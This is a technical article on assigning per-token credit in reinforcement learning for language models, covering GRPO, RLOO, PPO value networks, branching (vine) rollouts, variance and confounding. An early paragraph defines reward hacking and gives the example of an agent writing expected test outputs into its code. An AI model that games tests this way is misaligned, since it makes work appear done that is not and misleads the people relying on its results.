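# Branching rollouts from a shared prefix to assign credit in language model training

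## How a final reward becomes a training signal for each token

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to train models to solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out tasks with tools. The model usually gets a single score at the end, for an answer that may contain thousands of choices. Branching rollouts are a way to find out which of those choices mattered. The training system stops an answer partway through, has the model finish it several times from the same point, and uses the scores of the endings to assign credit to the decision made there.

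### From a written answer to a score

Suppose a prompt asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 6 nor 10, and a model works through the problem in ten steps. It decides to count the numbers divisible by 6 or 10 and subtract that count from 1,000. It finds 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10, notices that it has counted the multiples of 30 twice, and works out that there are 33 of them. These first eight steps are correct. In the ninth step, it should subtract 33 from the total of 266, but it adds them and gets 299. In the tenth step, it answers 701 instead of 767.

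A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and a sampler draws one. The policy is the model in training, viewed as this set of probabilities. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and a prefix is the prompt plus everything up to a given point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms of reinforcement learning, in which the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and taking the action just appends the token to the prefix. For an agent, meaning a model that works over many turns with tools such as a browser or a code runner, the prefix also includes what the tools returned.

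The verifier is the program or model that computes the final reward. Here it compares 701 with 767 and returns 0. It would have returned 1 if they matched. Such rewards take little computation, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but the reward alone is not enough to tell which step caused the failure.

A verifier's definition of success can also be wrong. A reward hack is behaviour that raises the computed reward without doing what the designers wanted to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formalises the problem as optimising an imperfect proxy and doing badly on the true reward. For instance, in programming tasks with public test suites, an agent could write the expected outputs straight into its code. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) changes the tests to try to close this loophole.

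### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average final reward, $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of a probability also equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Together these two facts turn the gradient of $J$ into an average that a computer can estimate by sampling rollouts:

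$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, $a_t$ is the token that came next, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave it. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log probability makes that token more likely after that prefix. The update makes the token more likely if the scalar weight $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $\Psi_t$ sets how strongly. Tool outputs contribute no terms of their own, because their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$.

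Assigning credit means choosing the weight $\Psi_t$. The crudest choice is the final reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a failed rollout contributes nothing, and a successful one pushes up the probability of every token it contains. Subtracting a baseline works better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that we can subtract any number that depends on the prefix but not on the choice of token without changing the expected gradient. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so a uniform push on all of them cancels out. A good baseline removes a lot of the noise in the gradient.

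*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several possible weights, including the total reward, the reward minus a baseline, and a quantity called the advantage. The advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any choice, but its true value is unknown during training, so every practical method has to estimate it.

### Value, action value and advantage

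The value of a prefix, $V(s)$, is the average final reward when the current policy continues from it. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the average final reward when the policy first takes step $a$ at prefix $s$ and then continues as usual. A step can be one token or a whole line of reasoning. The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

In the counting problem, the policy might continue the prefix that ends after the eighth step by subtracting the 33 with probability 0.75 or adding it with probability 0.25. After subtracting, it reaches 767 in 90% of rollouts. After adding, it still reaches 767 in 10%, for example by checking its work. The value of the prefix is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Subtracting has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, and adding has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. Weighted by how often the policy takes each step, the advantages always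 average to zero. These values depend on the current policy. Adding would still be wrong if training taught the model to correct its own mistakes more often, but its advantage would become less negative.

In plain text generation, a step only lengthens the prefix, so its action value is the value of the new prefix, and its advantage is the change in value from before the step to after it. Over a full rollout, the advantages sum to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. Suppose the policy solves the counting problem a quarter of the time, because many rollouts go wrong before the eighth step. In the failed rollout, the value rises from 0.25 to 0.7 over the first eight steps, drops to 0.1 at the ninth, and reaches 0 at the tenth, when the model commits to 701. The advantages are +0.45 for the first eight steps combined, −0.6 for the ninth and −0.1 for the tenth, which sum to −0.25.

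### One weight for the whole rollout

The most common methods never compute these separate credits. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of rollouts, 64 per question in that work, and scores them all. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation:

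$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every token of rollout $i$ receives the same number. This is called broadcast credit. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of a correct rollout gets about +1.73, and each token of a failed one gets about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the group provides no signal for favoring one rollout over another.

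RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_{i}=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

With the same eight rollouts, RLOO gives a correct one 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and a failed one 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Leaving each rollout out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that rollout, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. RLOO also gives every token in a rollout the same value.

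Broadcasting is a deliberate simplification, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) give an argument for it in *Back to Basics*. They applied RLOO to training on human preferences and held that the whole answer should count as a single action, since only the whole answer receives a reward. A pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each point. In their view, this makes the gradient much less noisy than in classical reinforcement learning, where training often starts from a random policy, so it is not worth accepting systematic error to reduce the noise further.

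### A second model that predicts the value

The older approach does estimate a separate weight for each token. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), normally trains a value network alongside the policy. For language models this is typically a copy of a pre-trained model whose output layer produces one number in place of token probabilities. At every prefix it predicts $V(s)$, and training shrinks the squared gap between that prediction and the reward the rollout went on to earn. (PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can push a token's probability, and GRPO keeps this limit.)

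One way to turn predicted values into weights is to use the change in predicted value from one token to the next. With perfect predictions, this would recover the credits in the counting example, including the −0.6 on the ninth step. Another way is to subtract the predicted value of the prefix from the final reward. That gives the ninth step 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 and the first step 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so a correct opening still gets a negative weight whenever the rollout fails. Generalised advantage estimation (Schulman et al., 2015) blends the two methods using a parameter $\lambda$. Relying more on the predictions and less on the actual reward reduces noise but carries more of the prediction errors into the gradient.

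*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value network. The network is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds much memory use and computation. It is also hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, but the reward typically arrives only at the last one.

### The credit assignment problem

GRPO assigns the same −0.58 to every token in the failed counting solution. It therefore penalizes the eight correct steps, which together raised the chance of success from 25% to 70%, as much per token as the step that ruined the solution. When a rollout succeeds despite a detour or a mistake, the update reinforces that detour or mistake along with everything else. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of connecting an action with a reward that comes much later.

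Broadcast credit pushes the policy in the right direction on average. Correct openings also appear in successful rollouts, where they get positive weight, and over enough samples good steps become more likely relative to bad ones. But each rollout mixes the effects of all its steps, and it can take many rollouts to separate them.

Failed answers can contain many correct steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the individual steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Only 14.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The sample was unusual because the researchers deliberately picked wrong solutions that looked convincing, and for most of the data the labelling stopped at the first error. Even so, the figures show that a final reward of 0 gives little information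 about the steps before it.

Weighting every token equally is a bigger problem in longer rollouts. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts an answer to a grade-school problem at around 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition. In one set-up for fixing real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and fails, the dozens of sensible actions that follow receive the same penalty as the error. Zhang calls equal weighting a crude approximation that still works for shorter rollouts.

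One approach is to use a process reward, which scores an intermediate step instead of the finished answer. The score often comes from a process reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) cautions that because this model is learned, it can misjudge steps, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

### Going back and trying again

Branching instead runs the policy again from the middle of a trajectory. The idea predates its use on language models. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained controllers for simulated robots and Atari games and described two ways of collecting experience. In the "single path" scheme, the policy runs through an episode, and the algorithm credits each action with the rewards that followed it in that run. In the "vine" scheme, named for its branching shape, the policy first produces a set of trunk trajectories. The algorithm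 then picks some of the states along them, tries several actions from each, and follows every action with a short new rollout. All the new rollouts from a given state used the same sequence of random numbers, which reduced the differences between them due to chance.

The vine scheme gave much better estimates of the advantage for the same number of sampled action values, but it required far more calls to the simulator. It also required a system that the experimenter could return to an arbitrary state. Simulated environments can allow this, although they often reset only to the beginning. A physical robot halfway through a stride cannot return to the exact position and speed it had a second earlier.

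This obstacle largely disappears for text. Kazemnejad and colleagues observe that the state is a string of tokens, so returning to it means feeding the prefix back into the model and sampling again. The cut point is the place where the run restarts. A branch is a new continuation from the cut point to a final score, and branches from the same cut point are siblings. Branch credit is an estimate of a step's advantage from sampled branches. In the counting problem, a trainer could estimate the ninth step's advantage of −0.6 by sampling branches from just before and just after it and scoring them with the verifier already in use, without a value network or a process reward model.

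With agents, feeding the text back in restores what the model had read and written but, as Zhang stresses, not the outside environment. If the agent deleted a file before the run stopped, the file is still missing when the branch begins, unless the training system also saved the state of the machine.

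## What a branch measures that the final reward alone does not

A step is helpful if it leads to a better outcome than would have happened otherwise, but the final reward measures only the outcome that did happen. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) borrowed a definition from statistics, where the causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with that treatment and the outcome with another. A policy usually has many other actions to choose from, so they compared each action with what the policy would normally do. An action's effect under this definition is exactly its advantage.

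Branching measures the advantage by experiment. All branches from a cut point share the same prefix, so nothing in the earlier text can explain why one succeeds and another fails. The sampler draws the next step at random, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to treatments. Pan and colleagues add the condition that the state must be fully observable, so that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Plain text generation meets this condition because the model's probabilities depend only on the prefix.

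Branch credit isolates the effect of a step better than a comparison between separate rollouts, which can differ in many other ways. Branching makes each credit less noisy but does not change the goal of training. Under idealised conditions, branch credit and broadcast credit push the policy in the same direction on average.

### Averaging outcomes before and after a step

Kazemnejad and colleagues carried the vine scheme over to language models. From a prefix $s$, the trainer samples $K$ continuations to the end and averages their rewards:

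$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

It does the same from $s'$, the prefix that ends just after the step, and subtracts:

$$\hat A(s,a)=\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)$$

The default is $K=9$. In the counting problem, the value is 0.7 before the faulty ninth step and 0.1 after it. Nine branches from each point might typically give six successes before the step and one after it. The estimated credit is then 1/9 − 6/9, or about −0.56, close to the true −0.6. The last step of a rollout needs no branches after it, since the verifier has already scored the finished answer.

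Branching at every token would take too much compute, so Kazemnejad and colleagues branch only between reasoning steps and give every token in a step the same credit. They use the extra continuations only to estimate values. They train the policy only on the original rollout, because the continuations have no step-by-step credit estimates.

The average reward after a step matters as much as the average before it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) built a tool that looks for the step that caused an agent's failure by resampling a step from the same policy and running the agent forward. Shah notes that it is easy to blame the wrong step, because resampling an early step also resamples every later one, including the step that really went wrong. Suppose the eighth step of the counting solution was routine and left the value at 0.7. Branches from just before it succeed 70% of the time, but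 the original run failed, so comparing only those two results would wrongly blame the eighth step. The vine estimator instead compares these branches with branches from just after the eighth step, which also succeed 70% of the time, and so gives the step nearly zero credit. Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than sampling error would explain.

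Branch credit therefore measures a total effect, which includes whatever the policy tends to do later, such as catching its own error.

With agents, some of the change in value comes from luck. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes an extension of Pan's approach that treats the environment's random responses as the moves of an imaginary player, nature, and splits a reward into the agent's contributions and nature's. If the branches after a tool call begin once the tool has responded, the credit for the call includes the luck of that response. This luck averages to zero, so it adds noise but no bias. Trainers can reduce such noise by giving all branches the same random draws, which removed 69% of the average spread between branches in an experiment in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026).

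### The same gradient on average

Broadcast credit with a baseline and branch credit have the same expected gradient if every rollout and every branch comes from the current policy, and the trainer neither clips the update nor divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

As with any baseline, a weight that depends only on the prefix contributes nothing on average. For any such number $c(s)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[c(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=c(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)=c(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

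Now take broadcast credit, with weight $R-b$, where $R$ is the final reward and $b$ is a baseline computed from other rollouts for the same prompt. Fix a prefix $s$ and the token $a$ that followed it, and average over all the ways the rollout could have continued. The average of $R$ is $Q(s,a)$ by definition. The first result allows $b$ to drop out and $V(s)$ to take its place:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\nabla\log\pi\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a)-b)\nabla\log\pi\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a)-V(s))\nabla\log\pi\right]$$

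The right-hand side weights each token by its advantage, and branch credit gives the same expression in expectation. For a fixed $s$ and $a$, branches that start after the token have expected reward $Q(s,a)$ and branches that start before it have expected reward $V(s)$, so the mean of $\hat A$ is the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

The argument also applies to steps of many tokens. The action value of any token in a step equals the value at the end of the step, averaged over the possible continuations from that token to the end of the step. The estimate from the start of the step does not depend on that token, so it acts as a baseline and cancels.

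The proof does not require many branches, and Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the gradient is unbiased for any $K\geq 1$. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove the matching result in *Branching Policy Optimization* for a variant in which branches from the same cut point serve as each other's baseline.

The case for branching therefore rests on how many samples each method needs.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a policy gradient into three parts, which come from sampling only some of the possible states, a single action in each state, and a single path after that action. A baseline reduces only the action part, while averaging $K$ branches that start after the action divides the path part by $K$. When they measured the parts for a simulated humanoid, using plain rewards, the path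 part was much larger than what a good baseline left of the action part, and the state part was small. The proportions may differ for language models. If training prompts vary a lot, the state part could be large, and extra branches from a prefix already visited do not reduce it.

He and colleagues calculate how much branching reduces variance when both methods use the same number of outcomes per comparison. The reward varies partly because some prefixes are more promising than others and partly because of what happens after the cut. Comparing siblings removes the part due to the prefix. Suppose half the prefixes at some depth have a value of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The reward variance over complete rollouts is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the prefix and 0.09 from the continuation, so comparing siblings removes 64% of the variance. If every prefix had a value of 0.5, it would remove none.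 The theorem describes the weight at a single cut and does not account for sampling one prefix $K$ times when $K$ independent rollouts would have visited $K$ prefixes. In their experiments with agents, the variance of the gradient's size still fell by about half at matched compute.

### What breaks the equality

Real training code departs from these conditions in several ways. For example, PPO and GRPO use clipping, which limits how far a batch can push a token's probability. Clipping sets an upper limit for tokens with positive weights and a lower limit for those with negative weights. A good step in a failed rollout has a negative broadcast weight, so the lower limit applies, but if its branch credit were positive, the upper limit would apply instead. Two sets of weights can therefore produce different clipped updates even when they agree on average. He and colleagues therefore state their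 proof for an update with no clipping and no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Trainers also often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts, so computing an exact gradient requires a correction factor, the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two policies. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) traces some of the bias in GRPO's gradient to missing ratios, including in the drift penalty. Branch averages also become outdated after an update, since they estimate values under the older policy.

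Dividing by the group's standard deviation does less harm within one prompt. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the division rescales the gradient without changing its direction, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. But the scale varies across prompts. If the model solves a prompt half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the gradient. At a 2% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the gradient is multiplied by about seven. The batch gradient therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves.

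The original GRPO also divides each rollout's weight by its length, so each token in a failed answer of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a failed answer of 500. Length depends on what the model writes after a given token, so the effect of this division does not cancel in expectation as a baseline's does, and a token that tends to lead to long failures is penalized too little. Later variants drop the division.

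Discarding groups in which every rollout got the same reward also introduces bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the weights in the remaining groups are biased estimates of the advantage, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not correct them. Suppose the model solves a prompt 5% of the time. A failed rollout's reward is then 0.05 below the model's average, but in groups of eight with at least one success, its average weight before division is about −0.15, three times too large. For a given prompt, the filter changes the size of the average update but not its direction, because the discarded groups would have contributed a gradient of zero. The weights are still misleading as measurements of how far a rollout's reward is from the model's average.

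### How much noise one credit carries

If a step raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55, its advantage is +0.10. With broadcast credit, the weight on this step in a single rollout depends on one final reward, which is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of that reward is $\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}$, or about 0.50, five times the advantage. For any baseline between 0 and 1, the weight is positive when the rollout succeeds and negative when it fails, so it has the right sign 55% of the time.

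With $K$ branches on each side of the step, both averages contribute noise:

$$\mathrm{sd}(\hat A)=\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{K}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{K}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.495}{K}}$$

With nine branches on each side, the estimated credit has a standard deviation of about 0.23. It has the right sign 58% of the time, is exactly zero 17% of the time and has the wrong sign 25% of the time, whereas broadcasting gives the wrong sign 45% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05, half the size of the effect, takes 198 branches on each side.

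Most of the improvement comes from the branches after the step. If the trainer used nine branches before the step but used the rollout's own final reward instead of averaging over branches after the step, the standard deviation would be 0.52, slightly worse than broadcasting with a perfect baseline.

Adjacent steps share an estimate, since the branches after the fourth step are also the branches before the fifth. This nearly halves the compute needed to score a whole rollout, but it also correlates the errors in the steps' credits. Suppose the value after the step in this example is 0.55, but seven of the nine branches there succeed by luck, giving an estimate of 0.78. If the other estimates are exact, the step gets a credit of +0.33 instead of +0.10. If the next step changed nothing, it gets −0.23 instead of 0. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the errors of neighbouring credits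 have a correlation of −0.5. These errors cancel in the sum over a full rollout, but a reader looking for the one bad step could easily pick a step whose credit is low only because the estimate before it was too high.

Branches estimate a prefix's value least precisely when the true value is near one half. When it is 0.98, the estimate from nine branches has a standard deviation of under 0.05. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared their estimates on competition mathematics with averages of 256 continuations, and 70% to 90% fell within 0.05 of those averages. Nine branches could not be that accurate if most prefixes had values near one half. The researchers also found that most steps barely change the chance of success. The true credit for those steps is close to zero, so any large estimate is noise.

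Training can tolerate a lot of this noise because each update averages over many steps and prompts. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine branches per prefix with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose with the number of branches, but even small numbers worked well.

### When a comparison between rollouts misleads

More samples eventually remove noise. They do not remove confounding, which arises when someone compares different rollouts according to what they contain. Suppose half of all prefixes are easy and half are hard, and the policy sometimes adds a step in which it re-checks its work. It does so at 10% of easy prefixes and 80% of hard ones. Re-checking raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 at easy prefixes and from 0.20 to 0.30 at hard ones. In 2,000 rollouts, half from each kind of prefix, the average counts are:

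| | With a re-check | Without a re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prefixes | 95 of 100 succeed | 810 of 900 succeed |
| Hard prefixes | 240 of 800 succeed | 40 of 200 succeed |
| All prefixes | 335 of 900 (37%) | 850 of 1,100 (77%) |

When all rollouts are pooled, those with a re-check do far worse, although the re-check helps at every prefix. The policy mostly re-checks when it is already likely to fail, so the pooled comparison mainly measures how likely failure was before the re-check. Even a million rollouts would give the same 37% and 77%. This mistake could enter training if a model learns to score steps from their wording without the text before them, or if a rule averages the rewards of all rollouts containing a certain phrase.

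Branches avoid confounding by comparing outcomes from the same prefix. At a hard prefix, where the value is 0.28, re-checking has an advantage of +0.02 and skipping has −0.08. At an easy prefix, re-checking has +0.045 and skipping has −0.005. These comparisons can still be imprecise. Reducing the standard deviation for a re-check at a hard prefix to 0.02, the size of the effect, would take about 1,000 branches on each side.

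The policy gradient does not make the pooling mistake either, at least in expectation, even with broadcast credit and one baseline for all prefixes. The gradient multiplies each weight by the change in log probability at the prefix where the choice took place. Let one parameter control the log-odds of re-checking. At a hard prefix, where the probability is 0.8, a sampled re-check contributes its weight times 0.2, and a skip contributes its weight times −0.8. With the overall success rate of 0.59 as the baseline, the average contribution is

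$$0.8\times0.2\times(0.30-0.59)+0.2\times(-0.8)\times(0.20-0.59)=0.16\times(0.30-0.20)=+0.016$$

Re-checking at a hard prefix usually fails and gets a negative weight, and skipping the re-check fails even more often. Skips are four times rarer, but each one moves the parameter four times as far, so on average the baseline cancels and only the difference between the success rates remains (0.30 for re-checking and 0.20 for skipping). The same calculation at an easy prefix gives +0.0045, so the updates at both prefixes move the policy towards re-checking.

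A small batch can easily push the update the other way, because 56% of visits to a hard prefix are a re-check followed by failure, and each of these lowers the probability of re-checking there. Group baselines help with part of the problem. Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for the prompt's difficulty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, but not for how badly a particular rollout has gone by the time the model decides to re-check.

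Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, which studied whether ten reasoning models' reviews of their earlier work were associated with correct answers. They warned that harder questions bring both more review and lower accuracy, so a raw correlation can mislead. They sampled 16 answers to each question, subtracted the question's average from every measurement, and correlated the differences. For most models, answers with a larger share of review were still less likely to be correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics.

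These results do not establish that reviewing hurts, because a model may review more on the same question when its solution has already gone wrong, and subtracting the question's average does not correct for that. Feng and colleagues then edited abandoned lines of reasoning out of incorrect answers and found that accuracy rose substantially, which is much better evidence that leaving a failed attempt in the text harms what follows. They would have had to branch from a prefix just before a review step to test its value directly.

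Zhang gives two conditions for comparing actions using recorded runs alone. Given everything in the record, the choice of action must be independent of the outcomes that each action would have produced, and every action compared must have had some chance of occurring. The first condition may fail for agents, because the environment can contain facts that the transcript omits. In Zhang's extreme example, an agent has two possible actions, and in the recorded runs its choice always matches a hidden setting that is equally likely to take either value. Every run succeeds. It could be that action 1 always works and action 0 works only under its own setting, in which case action 1 raises the success rate by one half on average. If the reverse is true, action 1 lowers the rate by one half. Both explanations fit the transcripts, so no number of them can show whether action 1 helps or hurts. Restoring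 the environment to the same state and running both actions, over enough runs, would show which explanation is correct.

### More chains of reasoning or more answers from each

A trainer with spare compute could sample more independent rollouts instead of branching. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the two choices mathematically in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (presented at ICML 2026). They split each answer at one point, where the model finishes its chain of reasoning and begins its final response. The trainer samples $K$ chains for a prompt and $M$ responses from each chain. It averages the $M$ rewards to score a chain, then normalises the scores within the group as GRPO does. Ordinary GRPO is the case where $M=1$.

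Their theorem gives the variance of one chain's estimated advantage, using a first-order approximation that treats the normalisation as linear near the true values. As the number of chains grows with $M$ fixed, the variance settles at

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{M\,\sigma_\pi^2}$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of the reward across responses to that chain, and $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance of the true values across chains. Extra chains pin down the group's mean and spread, but each chain still has only $M$ responses of its own. Raising $M$ with the number of chains fixed sends the variance to zero in proportion to $1/M$.

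Suppose a chain leads to a correct response 60% of the time, so that $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.24, and the true values of different chains have a standard deviation of 0.2, so that $\sigma_\pi^2$ is 0.04. With one response per chain, the noise variance is six times the variance of the real differences between chains, however many chains the trainer samples. Four responses per chain reduce the ratio to 1.5, and 24 reduce it to 0.25. The approximation is poor when the ratio is high, because the noise also inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks both signal and noise. The floor does not depend on this effect, because a single reward of 0 or 1 is not enough to distinguish a chain that works 60% of the time from one that works 40% of the time.

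The theorem assumes a fixed sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Lowering the temperature would make the responses more consistent, but it would also change the value the trainer is trying to estimate. The responses vary in practice. When Wang and colleagues sampled four completions from each chain on mathematics problems, the average reward variance was 38.5% of the maximum possible for a reward of 0 or 1.

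The authors call branching "potentially necessary" for accurate advantage estimates under these conditions, which is a narrower claim than saying training needs it. The floor applies to each chain's estimate, but the gradient averages over all the chains, so its noise keeps falling as the trainer adds more. Ordinary GRPO can therefore learn which kinds of reasoning work without scoring any one chain accurately.

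Their experiments suggest that the extra responses are nonetheless a good use of compute when the cut comes late. They trained a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters on 1,000 mathematics problems and tested it on grade-school questions. Four chains with one response each gave an accuracy of 62.5%, at 111 seconds per training step. Sixteen chains with one response each gave 65.1% at 225 seconds. Four chains with four responses each, also 16 scored answers, gave 70.6% at 133 seconds. The gradient spiked 5 times in training with four responses per chain, against 15 times with 16 chains. The accuracy advantage over 16 chains was smaller in other tests. On a programming benchmark it was 58.7% against 57.8%. In mathematics with a newer text-only model of 4 billion parameters, it was 18.1% against 17.9%, though each step took only about 55% as long as with 16 chains.

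## Choosing where to cut

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so a cut at a random point usually measures little except noise. Compute limits often allow only one or two cuts per rollout, while a long answer may contain more than a hundred sentences. The trainer therefore needs a way to guess which steps matter, using little compute, before branching.

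### How few steps matter

The advantage of a step depends on how often the policy takes it as well as on how good it is. If $Q(s,\text{other})$ is the average final reward when the policy does anything else at prefix $s$, then

$$A(s,a)=\left(1-\pi(a\mid s)\right)\left[Q(s,a)-Q(s,\text{other})\right]$$

For subtracting the 33 in the counting problem, this gives 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = +0.2, as before. A step's advantage is near zero if the alternatives would have worked about as well, for example when the policy picks between two phrasings of the same equation. It is also near zero if the step is essential but the policy almost always takes it.

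In *CARL* (2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a choice matters for agents that answer questions by searching and reading web pages. They resampled the agent's next action at 294 prefixes from 70 tasks, then finished every run by always choosing the most probable token, so that any spread in the reward came from the action alone. The reward hardly changed at more than half of the prefixes, but at about 10% its standard deviation was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1. Choosing a search query or a page to open mattered more than summarising a page or writing the answer, and the first few choices generally mattered more than later ones.

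Written reasoning can be just as uneven. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) samples 16 continuations from each of 128 line breaks in one long solution to a competition problem. The success rate changed by 0.25 or more at only eight of these breaks, so ten random cuts would hit fewer than one of them on average. Some of the eight may be due to chance, because two estimates from 16 continuations each can easily differ by 0.25 when the true value is near one half. In one stretch of the solution, every continuation succeeded, so siblings from a cut there would provide no signal.

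### Tokens, segments, thoughts and tool calls

Where to cut also depends on what counts as a step. Allowing cuts at any token gives the most freedom, but a cut mid-word produces siblings that differ for trivial reasons. Some methods cut at fixed lengths, which can split an expression in two. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* cuts only at line breaks, which separate steps in both mathematics and code, and scores at most 16 of them per rollout.

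In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model marks the boundaries itself. It is prompted to write a solution as a series of thoughts, each a self-contained piece of reasoning that ends with a set marker. In the programming experiments, a solution had about 17 thoughts. The model writes every rollout in this format, so restarting at a boundary does not make it continue from unfamiliar text. Numbering the thoughts also makes it possible to ask the model which one went wrong. The drawback of a longer unit is that all its tokens receive the same credit, even if a thought contains both a good idea and an arithmetic error.

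Tool calls are an obvious place to cut an agent's rollout, because they separate the agent's decisions from the environment's responses. But *APPO* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) found that the most uncertain positions in agents' rollouts were spread throughout the reasoning, not concentrated at tool calls. A trainer that cuts only at tool calls cannot separately test a plan that the agent settled on several paragraphs before the call.

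Tool use can also guide cuts inside ordinary reasoning. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for getting a reasoning model to start using code without training on worked examples. The method picks uncertain positions at the ends of clauses, skipping the last 20% of the rollout, where the model is mostly finalising its answer. It favours positions where the policy gives a high probability to a hint, such as the opening of a Python block, then inserts the hint and lets the model continue. Because the inserted text forces a tool call, comparing rollouts measures the effect of prompting the model to use code at that point, which can differ from the advantage of a tool call that the policy chose on its own.

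### Cutting where the policy is uncertain

The most common rule for placing cuts uses entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero and every sibling would begin with that token, so a cut there would be useless. Generating the rollout already produces the probabilities, so choosing cuts by entropy takes almost no extra compute.

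Shen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that entropy indicates where the choice of action matters. They estimated the entropy of whole actions, such as complete search queries, by sampling several at each prefix. Going by the effect size they report, a prefix where the choice mattered a lot has higher entropy than one where it mattered little about 71% of the time. Their method repeatedly branches from the prefix with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy. Training with this method gave an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 58.4, compared with 56.2 when they placed the branches at random.

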